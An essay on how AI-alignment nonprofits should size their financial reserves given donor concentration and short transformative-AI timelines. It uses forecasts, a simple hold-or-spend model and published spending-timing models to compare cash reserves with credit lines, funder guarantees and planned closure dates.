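In December 2025, Habryka thought Anthropic's staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. That would be almost nine times the total Manifund recorded from eight funders in 2025. If only a twentieth of the $5 billion went to alignment, it would add $250 million a year.

But this was a forecast of what people would want to give. Before a small nonprofit can spend the money, the staff who hold the shares must be able to sell or donate them, choose alignment over other causes, and find someone to assess the applicants. Cotra's experience suggests that assessment alone can delay funding for a long time.

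Alignment funding grew during 2026, but the new money was spread unevenly. Resolution started with $160 million from one funder, while Lightcone's donation page had reached less than half its target by June. Funders can now decide some small grants within days, which would have helped many of the people FTX let down. An established group that needs $2 million quickly has benefited much less, because SFF's main round still takes months.

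A hundred donors from one company also aren't a hundred independent sources of income, because their wealth depends on the same share price. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, too, is mostly a stake in one AI company. If investors lost confidence in AI, these donors could all cut back in the same year, just as FTX and Open Philanthropy's backers both lost wealth in 2022. A group that replaced half of Coefficient Giving's support with gifts from Anthropic staff would be safer if Coefficient changed its mind, but less safe in a crash in technology shares than one might expect from its longer list of donors.

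Some groups can't count on donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR refuses such donations, and MIRI's call for a halt to frontier AI development is likely to put off many of those employees.

The new donors can reduce the need for reserves, mainly by shortening the time it takes to replace a lost grant. A group that gets 70% of its income from one donor needs 8.4 months of reserves if replacing that donor takes a year, and 4.2 months if it takes six months. It can reasonably assume the shorter time if several of the new donors already know its work and have given it money. If none of them has ever given it a grant, it should still assume a year.

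## Do large reserves make sense if transformative AI may be only a few years away?

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it is only a few years away, an alignment nonprofit still has good reason to hold enough reserves to cover roughly six months of spending, but a second year of reserves is hard to justify. The second year would help only if a long funding crisis came before AI made the money useless.

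At some point, an alignment group's research will stop affecting how advanced AI turns out. By then, AI may have caused a catastrophe, someone may have solved alignment, or AI systems may do the research better than anyone the group could hire. Money the group hasn't spent by then will have bought no useful research. A group that spends $4 million a year and holds two years of reserves, as MIRI aims to, would have $8 million left, enough to have paid 20 more researchers $200,000 a year for two years.

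The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about donors in a comment in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects saved money to achieve far less later, because either people will have died or lost control, or things will be going well and funding will be plentiful.

### How soon forecasters expect it

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

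Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is almost as worried. On the current path, he sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects transformative AI to take longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

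A board deciding on next year's reserve needs an annual figure, so the table spreads each forecast evenly over the period it covers. The comparison is rough because the forecasts describe slightly different events.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 within a year | 33% |
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% before 2029 | More than 28% |
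| Erdil | About 20% before 2029 | 10% |

Patel says that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed the difference between their probabilities was not huge. That difference can still be large enough to change what a nonprofit should do with its savings.

### A simple model of holding or spending

The following model is only an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions. A nonprofit has a spare dollar, which it can spend now or hold for a year. Four numbers matter:

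- **h** is the chance that money stops being useful within the year;
- **r** is the investment return;
- **q** is the chance of a funding shock, such as the loss of the main donor;
- **k** is the value of a dollar in a shock relative to one spent now.

The dollar grows to 1 + r over the year, and there is a 1 − h chance that it is still useful at the end. It is then worth k times as much in a shock and the same as before if there is no shock. Holding beats spending if:

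**(1 − h)(1 + r)(qk + 1 − q) > 1**

If r is 5%, q is 15% and k is 3, a shock happens about once every seven years, and a dollar spent during a shock does three times as much good as one spent today. The last two brackets multiply to 1.05 × 1.30 = 1.365, so holding a dollar does more good than spending it today if h is below about 27%.

| Chance that money stops being useful | Calculation | Value of a held dollar | Better choice |
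|---|---|---|---|
| h = 10% | 0.90 × 1.365 | $1.23 | Hold |
| h = 35% | 0.65 × 1.365 | $0.89 | Spend |

Erdil's forecast is close to the first case and Christiano's to the second. Kokotajlo's, at just over 28%, is very near the break-even point.

The board faces the same choice again the next year. If the numbers stay the same, the chance that a shock comes before the money loses its use is:

**(1 − h)q ÷ [h + (1 − h)q]**

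The chance that a reserve would ever be needed for the emergency it was meant for is 57% when h is 10% and 22% when h is 35%.

### Why the first six months are worth more than the second year

A dollar can be worth several times as much in a crisis because it keeps a team together. Suppose a group with no savings goes two months without income and its staff leave. It then spends a year rebuilding, paying its full costs while doing only a third of its usual work. It loses two months of work during the gap and eight more during the rebuilding. Two months of savings would have prevented the loss of all ten months, which is five times the work the same money usually buys.

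Each dollar reserved for later months is worth less because fewer crises last long enough to need it. If the group finds a new donor after five months, the money for month 20 stays in the bank, and each dollar of it is worth only as much as an ordinary dollar.

The next table assumes a dollar is worth $5 if the group needs it in a crisis and $1 otherwise. It also assumes every crisis uses the first six months of the reserve, half use the next six, and one in 20 reaches the second year. The other numbers are the same as before.

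| Part of the reserve | k | Held dollar at h = 10% | Held dollar at h = 35% | Holding wins if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 5 | $1.51 | $1.09 | 40% |
| Months 7–12 | 3 | $1.23 | $0.89 | 27% |
| Months 13–24 | 1.2 | $0.97 | $0.70 | 8% |

With these inputs, the first six months of reserves are worth holding on all but the most extreme forecasts. A second year of reserves isn't worth holding even at Erdil's 10%, but it would be if h were about 5%, which is roughly the annual average that a 2040 median implies.

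A group whose donor would be unusually hard to replace should use different numbers. If half of its crises would last into the second year, that year would have the same value as months 7–12 in the table. Most of the disagreement over a two-year reserve should therefore be about how long it takes to find new money, and the arrival date of transformative AI matters mainly once the board has estimated this.

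### What the model leaves out

Very capable AI may not make money useless as soon as it arrives. If there is a 35% chance that it arrives this year, and a 50% chance that money would stay useful through the year even if it did, h is only 17.5%. A dollar with a k of 3 would then be worth holding. Boards that use the probability of AI's arrival as h may spend too fast.

The model also treats funding shocks and AI progress as unrelated, but a crash in the AI industry would affect both. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that frontier companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI.

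Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because funding would be worth far less in that world. A crash would probably slow AI progress, which would reduce urgency and lower k. But slower progress would also give alignment groups more years to be useful, which is a reason to want them to survive. A crash could also have a political cause that left the danger in place. Chen's example is a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor.

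A nonprofit shouldn't keep its emergency money in AI shares, whatever a crash does to k. If the shares fell by 80%, a dollar of reserves would become 20 cents. Even if each cent were then worth five times as much as usual, the nonprofit would have gained nothing by saving.

### Do the arguments for a large reserve still hold?

Reserves help a group hire, but if timelines are short, recruits can expect less security from any employer. Someone who thinks AI will transform their field within two years may care more about doing useful work in that time than about the employer's finances in year five.

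Guaranteeing a few recruits' pay also costs much less than holding a reserve for the whole organisation. If a group that spends $4 million a year hires three researchers at $200,000 each, it can set aside $1.2 million to guarantee their pay for two years. A two-year reserve for everyone would take $8 million. But the three researchers may not get much done if the rest of the staff have been laid off. The recruitment argument still supports a reserve that lasts long enough for the organisation to find new funding or close in an orderly way, which usually takes less than two years.

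A group that breaks up in 2027 may not have time to form again before transformative AI arrives. *We need unhobbled donors*, a LessWrong post, argues that it will become harder to train new people in time to contribute, and that groups ideally need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. This is a strong reason to hold some reserves, because a think tank that closes for six months can't regain its contacts in a legislature by hiring faster.

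Shorter timelines strengthen this argument only up to a point. In the example of the two-month gap, the group lost eight months of work over a year of rebuilding. If AI made the research irrelevant six months after the gap, the group would lose only four months of work while rebuilding, and each dollar would save three dollars' worth of work instead of five. The group would lose a larger share of the time left, but the money would save less work.

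**Uncertain timelines.** A nonprofit that spends everything by the end of 2027 could close just before a decade in which it was needed. Forecasts have changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. A writer on Redwood Research's blog had raised their estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, and called such guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report.

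All of these changes shortened timelines, but they also show how little anyone should rely on a single date. However, h already accounts for uncertainty about the date. A board that gives equal weight to an h of 10% and an h of 35% should use 22.5%. At a k of 3, a held dollar is then worth $1.06, which is a weak case for holding it. A dollar held for the second year of reserves is worth only 84 cents, so the case for a second year still clearly fails.

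In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Mia Taylor point out that some work is useful only if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. Their example is building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time. They add that postponing such work sometimes has drawbacks. This is a reason to start long projects now, and it counts as much against leaving the money in the bank as against spending it all on short-term work.

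A nonprofit has more reason than a donor to keep a minimum reserve, because a nonprofit that spends too early may not exist next year, whereas a donor who gives too early will just have less to give. *We need unhobbled donors* claims that existing donors lose little by giving too early compared with giving too late, which may be right for donors.

Money saved now could have better uses later, because automated research could let a small group do much more with each dollar. *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for this. In it, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, not before it. AI that truly substitutes for human workers would remove the difficulty of hiring, which now limits how fast organisations can grow. They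 also think that investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value.

Even a small increase in how much a dollar buys can change the model's result. With h at 35% and k at 3, holding is the better choice if a dollar buys at least 13% more next year. A second-year dollar would have to buy 42% more.

Investment returns matter as much. Tenfold growth over five years is about 58% a year. At that rate, holding a dollar would be better than spending it whenever h was below 37%, even if the nonprofit would never need that dollar in a crisis. But a nonprofit could hope for such returns only by investing heavily in AI, which is the wrong place for money it may need after an AI crash.

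Rising costs have the opposite effect. New funding lets more groups compete with each other and with AI companies for the same experienced researchers. If salaries and other costs rose by 15% in a year, the break-even h for a dollar with a k of 3 would fall from 27% to 16%. If they rose by 30%, it would fall to 5%. Computing costs are harder to predict. The price of a given amount of AI work may fall, but a group that studies the newest models may need much more AI work each year, and AI companies may keep their best systems for their own use.

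A political opening can also make money more valuable for a few weeks, but a group can prepare for one with a much smaller fund. A $300,000 campaign costs less than one month's spending for a group with a $4 million budget, so it hardly justifies another 12 months of reserves. Acting early also has an advantage, since the first groups to work on an issue can influence what later groups ask for.

### Published models of when to spend

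Economists and philosophers studied the timing of donations long before short AI timelines became common. In the simplest models, a donor with a low discount rate faces steady investment returns and diminishing returns to spending in any one year. According to the literature review in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, this earlier work emphasised investing now to spend more later. Transformative AI changes this result because it may set a deadline for spending.

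Toby Ord, a philosopher, was more interested in work than in money. In 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, described five ways in which the date of a piece of work affects its value:

- **Nearsightedness:** people see a distant problem less clearly, so later work is better aimed.
- **Course setting:** it is easier to change a field's direction early.
- **Self-improvement:** skills and tools that people gain early help with everything they do afterwards.
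- **Growth:** people who join early can recruit others.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in sequence, so it can't start at the last minute.

In 2014, Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, which has now ended. If transformative AI is two years away, a training programme has less time to justify its cost than it had then, and researchers can now see the systems they are worried about. But research that needs several steps in sequence has become more urgent, and holding money in reserve only delays it.

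*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) models all donors to AI safety as one group with a shared pot of money. In the model, spending early buys more research before the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Spending later lets investments grow, which pays for more research in total and leaves more for other good causes if AGI goes well.

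| When AGI is likely to arrive | What the model recommends |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely this decade | Invest everything |
| Median date within a few decades | Spend about 3% of capital a year |
| Median date has passed without AGI | Spend more slowly again |

Even with an aggressive timeline, the best spending rate in the same model never went above 5% a year. The writer said that the model was not correct. The rate is low partly because money left over after a good outcome still has value, but an alignment group's leftover reserve has much less value unless the group gives it away.

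Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates a spending schedule from the user's assumptions. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. They put the actual rate at no more than 3%. In most cases, the best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. This modest gain suggests that a somewhat wrong spending rate would not be disastrous under their assumptions.

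One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* objected that in all of its results, the fastest spending began after the single most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this is a reason to reject the model. It may not be, because even the most likely year may have only a small chance of being the right one, and the chance may fall slowly in later years while the field's capacity to use money keeps growing. But a schedule that peaks after the most likely date is a poor guide for a group that thinks AGI will probably arrive next year.

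The 2026 dispute between MacAskill and Manifund has no comparable formal model, but their recommendations differ widely. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

Manifund's reply gives two main reasons for giving now rather than waiting. The first is competition from other donors who also own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now and provide half of that year's funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the other donors' money will have grown too, and $10 billion might be only 1% of a $1 trillion total. The second is that organisations need time to work out what to do, build trust and learn from their mistakes, and money that arrives in 2029 can't make up for the years they missed.

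MacAskill partly shares the second worry and accepts that the whole argument might fail if growth depends on slow, real-world learning that AI can't speed up. He also favours spending now on things that will make later giving more effective. Manifund thinks this category includes much of what donors already fund.

The two sides also seem to have different goals. One reader of Manifund's reply suggested that MacAskill cares more about reaching the best possible future, given that humanity survives, than about preventing extinction. A donor with that goal could do much of the work after transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses how donors might spend money even after superintelligence. Most alignment groups are trying to prevent a takeover or catastrophe, so they can't wait that long.

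### What applies to a single nonprofit

The clearest lesson from these models for nonprofits is that expecting transformative AI sooner is a reason to spend faster. The models' specific percentages don't carry over, because they were designed for funders' capital. A nonprofit with $8 million in reserves and a $4 million annual budget spends half its balance each year, well above Cook and Corlouer's 35%, but its reserve doesn't shrink if donations replace the money. Comparing its spending with that rate therefore can't show whether 24 months of reserves is too much.

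The models also leave out the main purpose of a reserve, which is to protect an organisation that loses its grant while the rest of the field carries on. They omit this risk because they treat all donors as one. In the simple model above, setting q to zero removes the same risk, and holding is then worthwhile only when h is below 5%. A nonprofit may therefore sensibly keep six months of cash even if funders as a whole should spend quickly.

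Diminishing returns also affect nonprofits differently from large donors. A very large donor that tripled its spending in a year would run short of good projects. A nonprofit's reserve is far too small to have that effect on the field, though the nonprofit may run out of managers to supervise new staff. Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and a reserve of a few million dollars is closer to a small donor's savings than to a foundation's.

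If anyone should save for an intelligence explosion, funders probably should. A foundation can wait to see which groups are doing the best work, then pay them. A nonprofit's reserve can usually fund only that nonprofit, even if its research turns out to be a dead end. Nonprofits also hold little of the money. The eight groups whose 2024 accounts appear above had about $55 million in net assets between them, while Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million in 2025.

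Coefficient Giving says that transformative AI may arrive soon and that it has changed how it works so that it can act faster. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving". Faster giving makes a funding shock less likely for now, but it can make a later one worse if groups expand on temporary money. In global health, for example, Coefficient raised a $175 million commitment almost sixfold but called the increase a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). An alignment group that doubled its staff on a similar surge would need to know what it could afford when the surge ended.

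### Alternatives to holding cash

A nonprofit can get some of the protection of a reserve without leaving as much money idle. The table compares ways to do this for a group that spends $4 million a year and wants enough to cover about six months of expenses.

| Option | Money set aside now | If a grant is late | If the main donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | $2M | Covers the gap | Covers six months |
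| $2M credit line | None, apart from fees | Covers the gap | Leaves a debt the group may be unable to repay |
| Funder's guarantee | None | Helps if the promise includes delays | Covers six months, if another funder made the promise |
| Fixed-term contracts | Pay for the rest of each term | Little help | Limits what the group owes its staff |
| Planned closure date | Closing costs, plus a shrinking balance | Covers the gap until late in the plan | Brings the date forward |

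A credit line suits a group that knows it will receive income but not when. If a signed grant of $1 million arrives three months late, the group can borrow against it at 8% a year for about $20,000 in interest. Borrowing is much riskier when the group has lost a donor, because it has no income to repay the loan. Banks know this and may refuse or cancel credit at that point. Lightcone's experience suggests that an alignment nonprofit should arrange credit while its funding looks secure.

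It would be a bad idea for a group to borrow heavily on the theory that short timelines mean it will never have to repay, even if its leaders are confident in those timelines. If they were wrong, the group would fail owing money to people who had trusted it, and its directors would have borrowed without a reasonable plan to repay.

**Funder guarantees.** A funder could promise in writing to pay six months of a group's costs, $2 million in this case, if the group's main grant ends. With a 15% chance of a shock each year, the guarantee would cost the funder $300,000 a year on average, and the group could spend its own $2 million on research. The promise should be legally binding, specify exactly what triggers payment, and come from someone other than the main donor, who may be unable or unwilling to pay in a crisis.

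A guarantee would save time as well as money, because the funder would assess the group before the crisis. Few people can make these assessments. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is an average of at least $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach the groups that need it because there are so few grantmakers.

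A group can hire a researcher on an 18-month fixed-term contract and set aside the full $300,000 in pay at the start. The researcher knows how long the job is safe, and the group can shrink when the contract ends without breaking a promise. This suits a defined project, such as testing one generation of models, better than a research agenda, because people start looking for other jobs well before the contract ends and take what they have learned with them. A bonus for staying to the end would help, but researchers with permanent offers from AI companies may still turn the job down.

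A board that takes short timelines seriously could decide to spend its reserve and close by a fixed date. If a group has $8 million in reserves, receives $4 million a year, and plans to close in three years with $500,000 kept for closing costs, it can spend $6.5 million a year, 63% more than its income. If h, the annual chance that money stops being useful, is 35%, the chance that money would still be useful when the group closes is only 27%. If h is 10%, that chance is 73%, so the group would probably be shutting down while its work was still needed.

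The board can reduce that risk by reviewing the closure date every year. If AI progress slows and donors are still giving, the board can cut spending back to $4 million and keep the organization open. It must make the cut while there is still enough cash to dismiss the extra staff fairly, and it should tell recruits about the plan before they accept a job. Hiring gets harder as the closure date approaches, so setting one works best for groups that can do most of their work with their current staff.
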